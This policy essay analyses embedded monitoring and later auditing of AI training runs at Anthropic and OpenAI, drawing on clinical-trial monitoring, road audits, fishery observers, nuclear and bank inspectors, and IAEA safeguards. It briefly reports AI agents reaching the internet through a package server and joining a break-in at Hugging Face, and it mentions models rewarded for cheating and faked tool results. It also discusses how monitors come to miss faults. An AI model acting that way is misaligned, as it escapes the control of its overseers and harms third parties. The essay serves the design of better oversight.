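Anthropic could run a better comparison without collecting new data. It could give the same records and the same 28 person-weeks to a second team that took no part in the assessment and had no contact with Anthropic's researchers. If that team reached a similar estimate and also noticed the understatement in the public report, access to the records would explain most of what METR found. If the team misread the data in ways that a short conversation with staff would have corrected, that would be evidence for working closely with them.

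### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Thezvi considers that plausible, but notes that the announcement left out the stronger promise Altman made in September. The agreements fall well short of that promise. They are short pilots with limited access to staff, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

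The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged that it is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring systems, but the two organizations have not settled its scope. Calvin still considers the four projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards evaluations with a better scope and fewer restrictions.

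The sharpest criticism came from three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. They regard the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise and say its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, describes seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three are not neutral witnesses, since OpenAI had just dismissed them, but Balesni saw the negotiations first-hand, and the terms OpenAI later announced fit the description.

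OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the evaluators, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality while keeping the assessments independent. It published them partly to encourage discussion of what the norms should be. The worry about secrets is reasonable, because an evaluator who has worked inside one developer could be valuable to another. According to Reuters, one proposal in the autumn talks was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so it would need separate teams under such a rule.

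The dismissals may also affect what OpenAI's remaining employees are willing to tell the evaluators. Thezvi reports that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, employees who notice a problem during a training run now have to wonder whether they may mention it to an evaluator. In their September letter, the evaluators called for protection from retaliation. An access agreement could extend that protection to employees by stating what they may discuss and promising that nobody will be fired for answering an evaluator's questions within those limits.

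## Studies that compared presence with later checks in other fields

Researchers in medicine, public works and fishing have run more systematic comparisons than METR's two reviews at Anthropic allow. They gave similar hospitals or villages different checks, or compared fishing trips with and without an observer aboard. None of the studies changed only when the checker looked. Most varied how often someone visited or who did the checking, so the evidence about timing comes mostly from the details of the studies rather than their main comparisons.

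### Twice as many visits

A large clinical trial treats patients at dozens of hospitals and clinics. The sponsor sends monitors to these sites to compare the reported data with medical records, check consent forms and retrain staff who make mistakes. Their job differs from that of the data monitoring committees, which watch a trial's results for reasons to stop it. Site monitors come a few times a year at most, which is closer to periodic visits than to embedded monitoring.

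*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a Cochrane review by Klatte and colleagues (2021), found only eight studies that compared ways of monitoring a trial. Two large ones compared extensive visits with fewer visits aimed at the main risks. Major or critical problems were about as common under the lighter approach (1.03 times as common, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33), and extensive visits cost up to 3.4 times as much.

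Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe one such experiment, ADAMON, in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 clinical trials to either extensive or lighter monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors checked every patient's data against the medical records. Under lighter monitoring, they checked the most important data for a sample of patients and usually returned more often to sites with noticeable problems. Sites received an average of 5.4 visits under extensive monitoring and 2.7 under lighter monitoring. At or near the end of each trial, auditors from other institutions examined patient files, 1,618 in total, without knowing which kind of monitoring a site had received.

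The auditors found at least one major fault in 64.2% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the others. These raw figures mix easy trials with very complicated ones, so Brosteanu and colleagues compared sites only within the same trial. They worked with the log odds,

ln( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the share of patients with a major fault. The lighter regime changed the log odds by −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. If extensive visits left half of all patients with a fault, the upper limit of 0.33 would mean 58.2% under the lighter regime. So the extra visits might have spared about 8 patients in 100, but the best estimate is that they spared nobody.

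One reason is that many of the faults could not be corrected. If nobody measured a patient's blood count before the next round of chemotherapy, a monitor who noticed weeks later could only record the omission. Brosteanu and colleagues also blame needlessly complicated trial rules, which visits could not simplify. The visits also seem to have taught staff little, since the rate of faults was not consistently lower for patients who joined a site late than for those who joined early. In AI training, a monitor who finds that a faulty grader has already rewarded cheating also cannot undo the effect on the model, unless the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint.

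ADAMON's consent forms come closer to allowing a comparison of timing. In 1,402 cases, a monitor checked during the trial whether staff had obtained the patient's consent properly, and an auditor checked the same thing later.

| | Auditor found a problem | Auditor found none |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor had found a problem | 134 | 298 |
| Monitor had found none | 76 | 894 |

The monitors found problems in 432 cases, and in 298 of these the auditors no longer saw one. Brosteanu and colleagues attribute this to the monitors' follow-up, although some auditors may have judged a consent form less strictly. The auditors found problems in 210 cases, and the monitors had not reported 76 of these, more than a third. The auditors could find problems the monitors had missed because consent forms stay in the file, so both could read the same documents.

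Extra visits also helped with serious adverse events, meaning serious harm to a patient that staff must report promptly. Among the events that staff reported late or not at all, 18% were never reported at extensively monitored sites, compared with 31% at the others. A late report is still a fault, but the people responsible for safety at least learn what happened.

ADAMON compared two intensities of site visits, and every site knew that auditors would come. If expecting an audit made staff more careful, it did so in both groups, so the experiment could not detect that effect. Brosteanu and colleagues also excluded the riskiest trials, because even the lighter regime would have required nearly as much visiting as the heavier one. A frontier training run probably has more in common with the excluded trials than with those studied.

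### Sites that looked fine from a distance

In central monitoring, staff at the sponsor's office check the data that sites send in, much as a remote team would follow a training run through a feed. An international trial of HIV treatment tested whether site visits find problems that other checks miss. All its sites had central monitoring and checked their own work, and a randomly chosen group also received a visit every year. Cochrane reports that 6.4% of patients at the visited sites had a major or critical finding, compared with 3.8% at the others. The visits cost an extra $2 million and revealed problems that the other checks had missed, but none of these seriously affected patients' safety or the validity of the results.

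A sponsor could save money by visiting only the sites where the central data look suspicious. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested this approach in the TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (2018). Three cancer trials used triggers, which were mostly numerical thresholds, such as a site returning fewer than 80% of its expected forms. Whenever staff chose a site because of its triggers, the researchers paired it with a similar site that would not normally have received a visit at that time, and monitors visited both.

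In 42 pairs of visits, monitors found at least one new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the suspicious sites and 81.0% of the others. The difference of 7.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −8.3 to 22.5). The 81% is worrying for anyone who relies on a feed, because these sites gave little cause for concern from a distance and the count excludes problems that central monitoring had already found.

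Many of the problems concerned patients who should have signed a new consent form after the information about their treatment changed. Excluding those problems, the figures were 85.7% and 59.5%, so the triggers did have some value. Only three individual triggers had even a modest link with what monitors found. One was "general concern", which trial staff could use to record that something about a site bothered them. That link may be due to chance, because Stenning and colleagues tested many triggers without correcting for the number of tests. Even so, it is a reason to let people monitoring a training run follow up vague worries as well as detector alarms. TEMPER also supports reading some randomly chosen rollouts in addition to the flagged ones.

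TEMPER tested which sites to visit, not when to visit them. A follow-up paper, *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2020), examined whether the visits had been necessary at all. The researchers designed 56 central checks or changes in procedure that might have caught or prevented the 312 major and critical findings, then asked trial staff whether these were practical and received 87 replies. On this basis, feasible measures could have dealt with 306 of the findings.

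Cragg and colleagues call this a best case. They designed the measures after seeing the problems, and a sponsor that adopted all of them would need a lot of extra staff time. The next trial might also go wrong in other ways. After reading an incident report, people can usually think of an alert that would have caught the incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

In two of the six remaining findings, the site had wrongly reported on a form that a particular kind of serious event had not occurred. In another, staff had graded a life-threatening event as a much milder one. Two more involved wrong information about the medicines a patient was taking when the trial began, and the last was an unreported event that had prolonged a hospital stay. The central office could not have detected these by studying the data more closely, because the data were wrong when they arrived and somebody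 had to read the medical notes to find the errors. The nearest equivalent in a training run is a transcript with a faked tool result, though a checker who has the tool server's log can expose that without being on site.

Researchers have also found that the number of findings is a poor measure of a monitoring visit's value. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (2017) recorded 2,961 findings from 214 visits in Basel, and about 95% concerned administration or patients' rights. The monitors worried that they would miss systematic errors if visits were rare. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites evidence that central statistical monitoring improves several measures of data quality.

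### Audits and villagers on Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared two ways of reducing theft from road projects. The experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each building a road with public money. Engineers independently estimated the price and quantity of everything that went into each road. The study measured theft as the difference between the village's official spending and the engineers' estimate.

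The government normally audited about 4% of projects. In roughly half of the villages, Olken raised this to 100% and made sure the people running the project knew. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. Other villages received help to involve more residents in monitoring the project, but this had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which Olken notes made up three quarters of the spending.

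Olken suggests that the residents had a free-rider problem. A worker who has not been paid has a personal reason to complain, but everyone shares the loss from a road with too little gravel, so each resident can leave the complaint to somebody else. Expertise may also matter, because workers know what they were paid, but it takes an engineer to judge how much material is under a road surface. An on-site generalist at an AI company might similarly lack the expertise to judge technical work.

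*Controlling Corruption*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the audits worked even though the agency that carried them out was often considered corrupt itself. The audits led villages to put more materials into the roads but did not change the prices the villages reported. The same summary puts corruption at more than 20% of reported budgets, so the audits removed at most about two fifths of it. This is one of the few measurements of deterrence that bear on the choice between monitors and auditors, and it measures the effect of an audit that people expected. The earlier assumption that a live monitor would halve deliberate breaches is therefore not absurd, but that figure overstates what the monitor adds if a well-publicised audit would achieve nearly as much.

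The two checks may also interfere with each other. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in another paper called *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that residents' participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages where an audit was not guaranteed, but the effect disappeared where one was. They argue that a credible audit discourages people from doing their own monitoring. Their result is less secure than Olken's main finding because it comes from dividing an existing experiment into smaller groups. But it suggests that if an embedded monitor and an auditor are both used, each may assume that the other is handling the difficult parts. Their contracts should state which faults each has to look for.

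Olken's experiment compares government auditors with villagers, and a guaranteed audit with an unlikely one. It can't separate the effect of checking later from the effect of checking with more authority. Roads are also easy to audit because engineers can still measure the materials after the money has been spent.

### Fishing boats with an observer aboard

Fishing crews throw some of their catch back into the sea. An official who meets the boat in port can weigh the landed catch but cannot see these discards. Many fisheries therefore put observers on some boats and use their records to estimate discards on the rest. The estimate is accurate only if crews fish the same way without an observer aboard.

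Faunce and Barbeaux (2011), in *The frequency and quantity of Alaskan groundfish catcher-vessel landings*, explain why Alaskan crews might fish differently with an observer aboard. Trips with an observer cost more. Officials also used the rate of unwanted catch on observed trips to estimate unwanted catch on unobserved ones, based on the fish landed, and deducted the estimate from the quota. A captain who caught fewer unwanted fish with an observer aboard could therefore lower the estimate for the whole fleet. Crews also had some say in when and where they carried observers. This can make the observed trips unrepresentative, which is called a deployment effect, in addition to any observer effect.

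The error can be large even if crews change their behaviour only slightly. Suppose a fleet makes 100 trips, 20 of them with an observer, and boats discard 8 tonnes on each observed trip and 10 on each of the others. Officials who applied the observed rate to every trip would estimate 800 tonnes, but the true total is 20 × 8 + 80 × 10 = 960 tonnes. If they observe 40 trips, the estimate is still 800 tonnes and the true total is 920. The extra observers make the estimate look more precise, but it still assumes that boats discard 8 tonnes on each unobserved trip. A monitor who estimates the rate of some behaviour from observed days of a training run could make the same mistake if staff act differently on those days.

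Measuring an observer effect is awkward because nobody records discards on unobserved trips. Researchers compare something that exists for every trip, such as the weight of fish landed or the length of the trip. Duarte and Cadrin (2024), in *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data*, describe a method that Benoît and Allard published in 2009. It compares trips that the same boat made one after the other, so that differences between boats and seasons largely cancel out. For a pair with one observed trip (O) and one unobserved trip (U), the relative change is

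Δ = (G_O − G_U) / Ḡ_U,

where G is the weight landed and Ḡ_U is the boat's average on unobserved trips. If a boat lands 1,600 kilograms with an observer and 2,000 on the next trip without one, and it averages 2,000 on unobserved trips, Δ is −20%. One such pair means little, since catches vary anyway. Benoît and Allard therefore calculated the same change for pairs of consecutive unobserved trips. If the two sets of changes have clearly different distributions, crews probably behave differently when watched.

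Faunce and Barbeaux instead used a statistical model of landings that accounted for the boat, its size, its gear and the season. They concluded that there was an observer effect if removing the term for the observer's presence made the model fit the data noticeably worse.

Duarte and Cadrin tested these methods on simulated fleets of 100 boats, in which they controlled whether there was an observer effect. The simplest comparison of averages worked only if the observed trips were chosen at random. Faunce and Barbeaux's model still worked when the choice was skewed, but often missed small effects. Benoît and Allard's pairs could reveal smaller effects, but produced many false alarms and misses once observers covered more than about 60% of trips. In the New England groundfish fishery, the methods gave conflicting results. So a single test that finds no observer effect is weak evidence that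 none exists.

An AI developer could use the same approach by choosing at random the days on which a monitor attends and comparing something that its systems record every day, such as the number of entries in the intervention log. Random choice would rule out a deployment effect. But suppose the daily number varies with a standard deviation of 40% of its average, and staff make 20% fewer entries when the monitor is there. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the developer would need

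n ≈ 2 × (2.8 × 0.40 / 0.20)² ≈ 63

days of each kind, or about four months in total. Few training runs last that long, so the developer would have to combine several. A monitor could get a quicker, rougher answer by comparing its own notes with what staff wrote about the same events. Morrell, Dettloff and colleagues, in *Quantification of “observer effect” in the United States Atlantic pelagic longline fishery*, use a similar pair of sources, the captains' reports of their catches and the observers' data.

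### Cameras in place of people

Karp and McElderry wrote in *Catch monitoring by fisheries observers in the United States and Canada* that only observers at sea could provide independent, verifiable information on discards. Regulators have since begun to use cameras as well. The UK government reports on an English trial, begun in March 2011, that used cameras to check the catch records and discards of 12 boats fishing for North Sea cod and three fishing for sole in the western Channel. Discards were minimal, but the crews knew about the cameras, so the result can't show how much the boats would have discarded without them.

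A camera does part of an observer's job and part of an auditor's. It has to be on the boat during the trip, but someone can watch the recording weeks later, more than once, and with a specialist's help. It preserves evidence that would otherwise be lost, provided that it covers the right part of the deck. A log kept outside the model's control can preserve evidence from a training run in the same way.

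From 2010 to 2019, observers covered between 14% and 32% of New England's groundfish trips. In 2021 the fishery's managers raised the target to 100%, using observers and cameras together. Full coverage removes the need to estimate what happened on unobserved trips. If crews discard less when they are watched, they will do so on every trip, which makes the observer effect a benefit. However, researchers can no longer measure the effect, because they have no unobserved trips for comparison.

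### Which conditions favour presence

Only the results on consent forms come close to comparing an earlier check with a later one. The other results concern how intensive the checks were, where they were done, what was chosen for checking, or what type of checker did them.

| Study | What differed | Result | Did it test timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON, main result | Number and thoroughness of visits | No detectable difference in the faults that remained | No |
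| ADAMON, consent forms | Visits during the trial and an audit at or near its end | Most problems the monitors found had gone by the audit; auditors found 76 more | Partly, but the auditors saw forms that monitors had already helped to correct |
| HIV treatment trial | Yearly visits added to central monitoring | Findings in 6.4% of patients with visits, 3.8% without | No |
| TEMPER | Suspicious and unsuspicious sites | New serious problems at 88.1% and 81.0% of sites | No |
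| Olken | Probability of an audit; participation by residents | Certain audits cut missing spending by about eight points; participation did little on average | No |
| Fisheries | Trips with and without an observer | Crews have reasons to fish differently when watched, and the tests often disagree about whether they do | No |

Being present has the clearest advantage over checking later when the evidence disappears. Nobody in port can count the fish that a crew discarded at sea, but auditors could still read consent forms afterwards, and engineers could still measure roads. For a training run, this favours later checks of checkpoints and stored rollouts, and live checks of anything the developer does not record.

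In ADAMON, checking a sample of patients gave nearly the same picture as a full check. Among patients whose files the monitors checked for every type of fault, they found at least one fault in 62.0% under the extensive regime and 64.1% under the lighter one. However, those faults were extremely common. A sample of 30 patients is enough to find a problem that affects six in ten, but a sample of 30 rollouts will almost certainly miss cheating that occurs in one of every 10,000. The clinical studies therefore support light monitoring of common faults and offer little reassurance about rare ones.

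Expertise and access to the original record seem to matter more than when the check takes place. Javanese villagers were present throughout but had little effect on missing materials. The central offices in TEMPER received data throughout the trial but still missed problems that a monitor could find by reading a few medical files.

The remaining condition is how people respond when someone finds a fault. Some audits changed how villages spent their money. But in some ADAMON trials, sponsors responded so weakly to the monitors' reports that systematic problems continued, and more frequent visits would not have fixed that. In fisheries, penalties that depend only on what an observer sees give crews no reason to behave better on unobserved trips. An AI developer's obligations should therefore cover the whole training run, including the parts that no monitor watched, and a later auditor should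 be able to examine those parts too.

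## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

For decades, American regulators have stationed inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants and inside the largest banks. These resident inspectors are the closest existing equivalent of an embedded monitor. None of the studies in medicine, public works or fishing stationed a checker permanently at one site. According to Infobae, when Anthropic announced METR's access, it compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the biggest banks to detect risks before they affect the public. There are good records of how resident inspectors work and what they missed while on site.

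### Two inspectors at every plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, once sent all its inspectors from five regional offices. *Is It Working*, an early review of the resident programme, estimates that these inspectors spent about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing and evaluating inspections. In June 1974 the agency began a two-year trial in which some inspectors worked at or near the plants. The commissioners approved the idea after a study in 1977, and the full programme began the following year. They wanted inspectors to know more about conditions at the plants, verify the operators' work independently and respond faster to incidents.

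Each plant has at least two residents, and in 2022 the NRC had about 150 in all. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. They also read the company's own reports of faults and check that the faults were fixed. They do some of this work on evenings and weekends.

Federal rules require plant owners to give inspectors what the NRC calls "unfettered access", along with the equipment and support they need. The owners pay for inspections through fees, but the NRC employs the inspectors and decides what they examine.

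Since April 2000 every plant has received the same baseline inspections, and a finding of more than low safety significance brings extra ones. The agency grades findings and performance indicators from green to red, and an "action matrix" links the results to its response. Residents are generalists, so specialists visit from the regional offices to inspect areas such as fire protection, security and radiation. Each plant has 10 to 25 such inspections a year, according to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*.

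Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, which makes friendships with its staff likely. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships. They may stay at one plant for at most seven years. They also inspect other sites to stay objective, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*.

The agency has not always assigned staff to the type of reactor they knew. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a trainee with long experience of pressurised-water reactors whom the agency assigned to boiling-water reactors, a different design. The agency sent another recruit, who had just done well in the boiling-water course, to a pressurised-water plant.

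### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water plant in Ohio. Its reactor vessel had a carbon-steel lid 6.63 inches thick, with a thin stainless-steel lining and dozens of nozzles through which control rods entered. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the reaction by absorbing neutrons. When a nozzle cracked, water leaked out and turned to steam, leaving concentrated acid on the lid that ate into the steel.

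On 5 March 2002, a cracked nozzle tipped sideways as a repair machine withdrew from it. The surrounding steel should have made that impossible, so plant staff looked closer and found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through the steel. Only the lining, which was not designed to hold pressure, still held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes the discovery as chance. The company was looking only for cracks, as the NRC had asked after a similar plant found some.

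An NRC task force then spent the summer establishing why the agency had not prevented this. Its account, the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, lists signs that had been visible for years:

- The reactor normally lost less than 0.1 gallons of water a minute to unidentified leaks. From May 1999 it lost between 0.1 and 0.3.
- Boric acid clogged the coolers that kept down the air temperature around the reactor. Staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and 11 more times by February 2002.
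- Filters on the radiation monitors had needed changing once a month. In late 1998 staff began changing them weekly, and at times daily. In 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown dust, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak.
- Staff found boric acid on the lid during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000.

The company blamed leaking valves and flanges. It inspected the flanges in 1999 and found no leak, but many of its staff kept blaming them.

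The residents knew most of this. At the start of the 2000 shutdown, the senior resident learned of boric acid on the lid but did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He later remembered a small amount of white crystals, and he trusted the company to deal with them because he had favourably reviewed its corrosion programme the year before. The company's fault report, which included photographs, described about 15 gallons of red-brown material, but he was not certain which of the company's reports he had read.

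Other people also had chances to catch the problem. A visiting inspector watched tests on the lid in the same week that the company filmed the deposits, and recalled nothing unusual. His supervisors had discussed the clogged coolers and filters at their daily meetings for about three years. In 2001 a team that came to check how the company handled its faults read a one-line summary, "boric acid leakage from the weep holes", and chose other cases to examine. The full report described the colour, amount and location of the deposits, but a plant can write thousands of such reports a year.

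In terms of the earlier detection model, coverage was high but the chance of recognition was low. The task force thought someone had to connect three facts: the plant had been leaking for years from an unknown source, carbon steel was corroding somewhere, and the company's explanation for the deposits on the lid was weak. It wrote that the residents were in "a unique position" to have this information and knew most or all of it by the 2000 shutdown.

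#### Why nobody connected the facts

Davis-Besse was thought to be a good plant, and the regional office was busy with three other sites that had been shut down for long periods, so it gave Davis-Besse fewer people and less attention. For about a year from November 1998, when problems with the filters and coolers were at their worst, the plant had one resident inspector instead of two. In 1999 it received 1,422 hours of inspection, just over half the regional average of 2,558 for single-reactor plants. Two successive residents arrived before they had qualified as reactor inspectors. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained on boric acid corrosion.

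The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting corrosion programmes, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. It cancelled the procedure for lack of use in September 2001, less than six months before the discovery.

The company also gave false accounts of the lid's condition. It told staff in a newsletter that they had successfully cleaned the lid in 2000, although managers knew that deposits remained. Its quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid, without having looked at it or watched the video. In April 2001 the company told an NRC commissioner that it had cleaned and inspected the lid during earlier shutdowns and found no leaks. An outside monitor who relies on an AI developer's internal audit could be misled by the same sort of mistake.

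The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the agency, the company and the industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks. It also blamed the company for neglecting safety problems and the agency for failing to put together what it knew. It made 51 recommendations, and a senior management team endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The recommendations included minimum staffing for resident inspectors, training in "a questioning attitude" and longer follow-up of problems that had not yet become formal findings.

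The task force had an advantage over the residents because it knew there was a hole, but it worked largely from documents, interviews and videotapes, most of which had existed since 2000. A new reviewer who went through the same files that summer, even one who lived far from the plant, would have had a fair chance of asking where the rust came from.

### What JPMorgan's examiners were told

Large American banks have resident examiners from more than one agency. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises their parent companies. The OCC assigns each of the largest banks a team led by an examiner-in-charge, with specialists in areas such as lending, trading and computer systems. Comptroller Thomas Curry told the Senate in June 2012 that about 65 OCC examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase.

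Examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records. Neither they nor the bank may normally publish what the examiners learn and conclude, because it is confidential supervisory information. The OCC moves its examiners-in-charge to another bank after five years at most, and federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency.

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits. Their positions were so large that other traders called one of them the London Whale. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations investigated for nine months and published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* in March 2013. The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin,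 said that the operation "hid losses, dodged oversight and misinformed the public" (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

According to the subcommittee, the OCC examined the Chief Investment Office in 2010 and asked it to document its investment decisions better. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not make sure the bank complied. In January 2012 the bank told examiners it planned to shrink the portfolio, but the traders roughly tripled it over the next three months.

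In January, the bank notified the examiners that it had exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. It also notified them of a new way of calculating that figure, which cut the office's reported risk by about half. The examiners did not question either notification, and they did not notice when some of the office's regular reports stopped coming. They learned from the press in April how large the positions were.

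The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses* makes clear that both the bank and its regulator failed. It would be unfair to equate the two failures, because examiners who receive false information are in a worse position than those who ignore true information. But examiners could have noticed the missing reports and the new risk calculation without any inside knowledge. To catch missing reports, an embedded monitor can keep a list of every report and data feed it should receive and use software that raises an alarm when one is late. To catch changed calculations, it can require the developer to run the old and new versions of any detector or test side by side for a while, so that nobody mistakes an improvement caused by a new formula for a safer model.

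### Examiners who did not want to push

People who notice a problem can fail to act on it because of capture, the drift of a checker towards the interests of the organisation it checks. Beim (2014) told the Senate that in 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked him, a finance professor, to study the bank's supervision. Beim and his team interviewed people at the New York Fed about what had gone wrong before the financial crisis.

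Some supervisors had offices inside the major banks. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports Beim's conclusion that they lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, and that the Fed's culture did not encourage them to. Many were reluctant to press banks to change. Examiners said they badly needed senior managers' support when a bank complained that they were intrusive, and that not getting it was demoralising.

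One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote. He says that senior Fed officers later asked him, without giving a reason, to remove it, and that he refused (PropertyCasualty360, *Inside the New York Fed*, 2014).

Beim relied on interviews, and people who have just lived through a crisis may exaggerate how timid their colleagues were. He also had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. Still, if the supervisor was even roughly right about the three weeks, rotating examiners every five or seven years comes far too late to prevent capture, though it may limit how deep the capture goes. Managers who back their examiners in a dispute could probably do more, and for an AI monitor those managers have to be outside the developer.

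Complaints continued after the Beim report. In 2014, former employees made what a senator called "troubling reports" about the New York Fed's examination teams, according to *Senate Hearing 113-570*.

### Evidence that supervision works

Investigators write reports on failures but not on losses that examiners prevented. To estimate the effect of supervision, economists have therefore looked for banks that received more or less of it for reasons unrelated to their riskiness.

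*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks of similar size that receive different amounts of supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into districts, and supervisors spend more time on the largest few banks in each. A bank that ranks near the top in one district may therefore get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks much lower in another. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

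In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche used an office move to study what happens when supervision declines. In 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not relocate, and examinations fell sharply. Savings and loans in the region then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere. The region was also heading into a severe slump in oil and property, so the result depends on how well the comparison separates the effect of the slump from the effect of weaker supervision. But the timing of the move was unrelated to how the institutions were behaving, so this is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

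Both studies measure how much supervision a bank received. Neither compares examiners stationed at a bank with examiners who visit it, so the studies are stronger evidence for supervision than for keeping examiners on site. They also weaken the argument that the London losses show resident examiners are useless, because supervision can lower risk across hundreds of banks and still miss one spectacular case.

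The finding about growth is relevant to developers who fear that outside checks will slow them down, but it comes from ordinary banks under long-established rules. Having to stop a training run would also delay an AI developer in a way that an examination does not delay a bank.

### Seals, cameras and deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It has too few inspectors to put one in every facility, so most of its checks combine visits with monitoring equipment that runs between visits. Each country declares what material it has and where. Inspectors count the items, measure a sample and compare the results with the declaration.

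After measuring a container of nuclear material, an inspector may put a tamper-evident seal on it and point a camera at the store. At the next visit, an intact seal and an unbroken recording show that the contents have not changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this continuity of knowledge. If the seal is damaged or the camera has failed, continuity is lost, and inspectors may have to measure everything in the store again. A hash of a checkpoint works like a seal. Similarly, a monitor who finds a gap in the logs should retest the model rather than assume that nothing happened during the gap.

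The International Atomic Energy Agency bases how often it checks nuclear material on how long someone would need to turn it into weapon components. Its *Safeguards Glossary* calls this the conversion time and sets a timeliness goal for each kind of material.

| Material | Approximate conversion time | Timeliness goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
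| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals apply to a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The goals are compromises, since a country starting with plutonium metal could finish the conversion well within the month that the agency allows itself for detection.

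A monitor of AI training can set its schedule in the same way. A check is soon enough only if

interval between checks + time to analyse + time to respond ≤ time from first sign to serious harm.

Davis-Besse failed this test because the plant inspected its lid roughly every 24 months, and leaking boric acid could penetrate the lid in about 20. Laboratory tests had shown that the acid could eat through steel at about 4 inches a year, and the lid was 6.63 inches thick. The schedule therefore did not guarantee an inspection before the acid got through. The actual corrosion had probably begun around 1996 and gone more slowly, which gave inspectors several chances to find it.

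At OpenAI, agents first used the package server to reach the internet on 26 May 2026, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If analysis takes three days and stopping the agents takes one, a check every six weeks would have been just frequent enough to stop them before the break-in. The attack was over in two and a half days, so interrupting it would have required checks several times a day, with automatic alarms. Checks for a broken grader that slowly makes a model worse can be less frequent. A single inspection schedule for a whole training run will therefore be too slow for some faults and wasteful for others.

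The IAEA's task is easier in one respect, because physics fixes the conversion time for plutonium. The corresponding time for an AI agent gets shorter with each more capable model, so a monitor should recalculate it before every run.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work to settled standards. A resident at a nuclear plant, for example, can look up how much water a reactor may lose. OpenAI says that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, so a monitor has only the plan for the run and its own judgement. But standards can still miss a serious problem, as they did at Davis-Besse. The leak indicator turns from green to white at half the permitted leakage, or 0.5 gallons a minute at this plant, and the leak stayed below that level after May 1999. Regional staff said the low leak rate was one reason they weren't worried, although tests had shown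 that a leak too small to measure could do the damage.

The gap in legal powers is wider. An NRC inspector has a legal right to enter the plant, and the agency can order a shutdown. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Infobae lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator should meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. The list does not include the power to compel the developer to act, which a bank examiner has and an ordinary consultant lacks.

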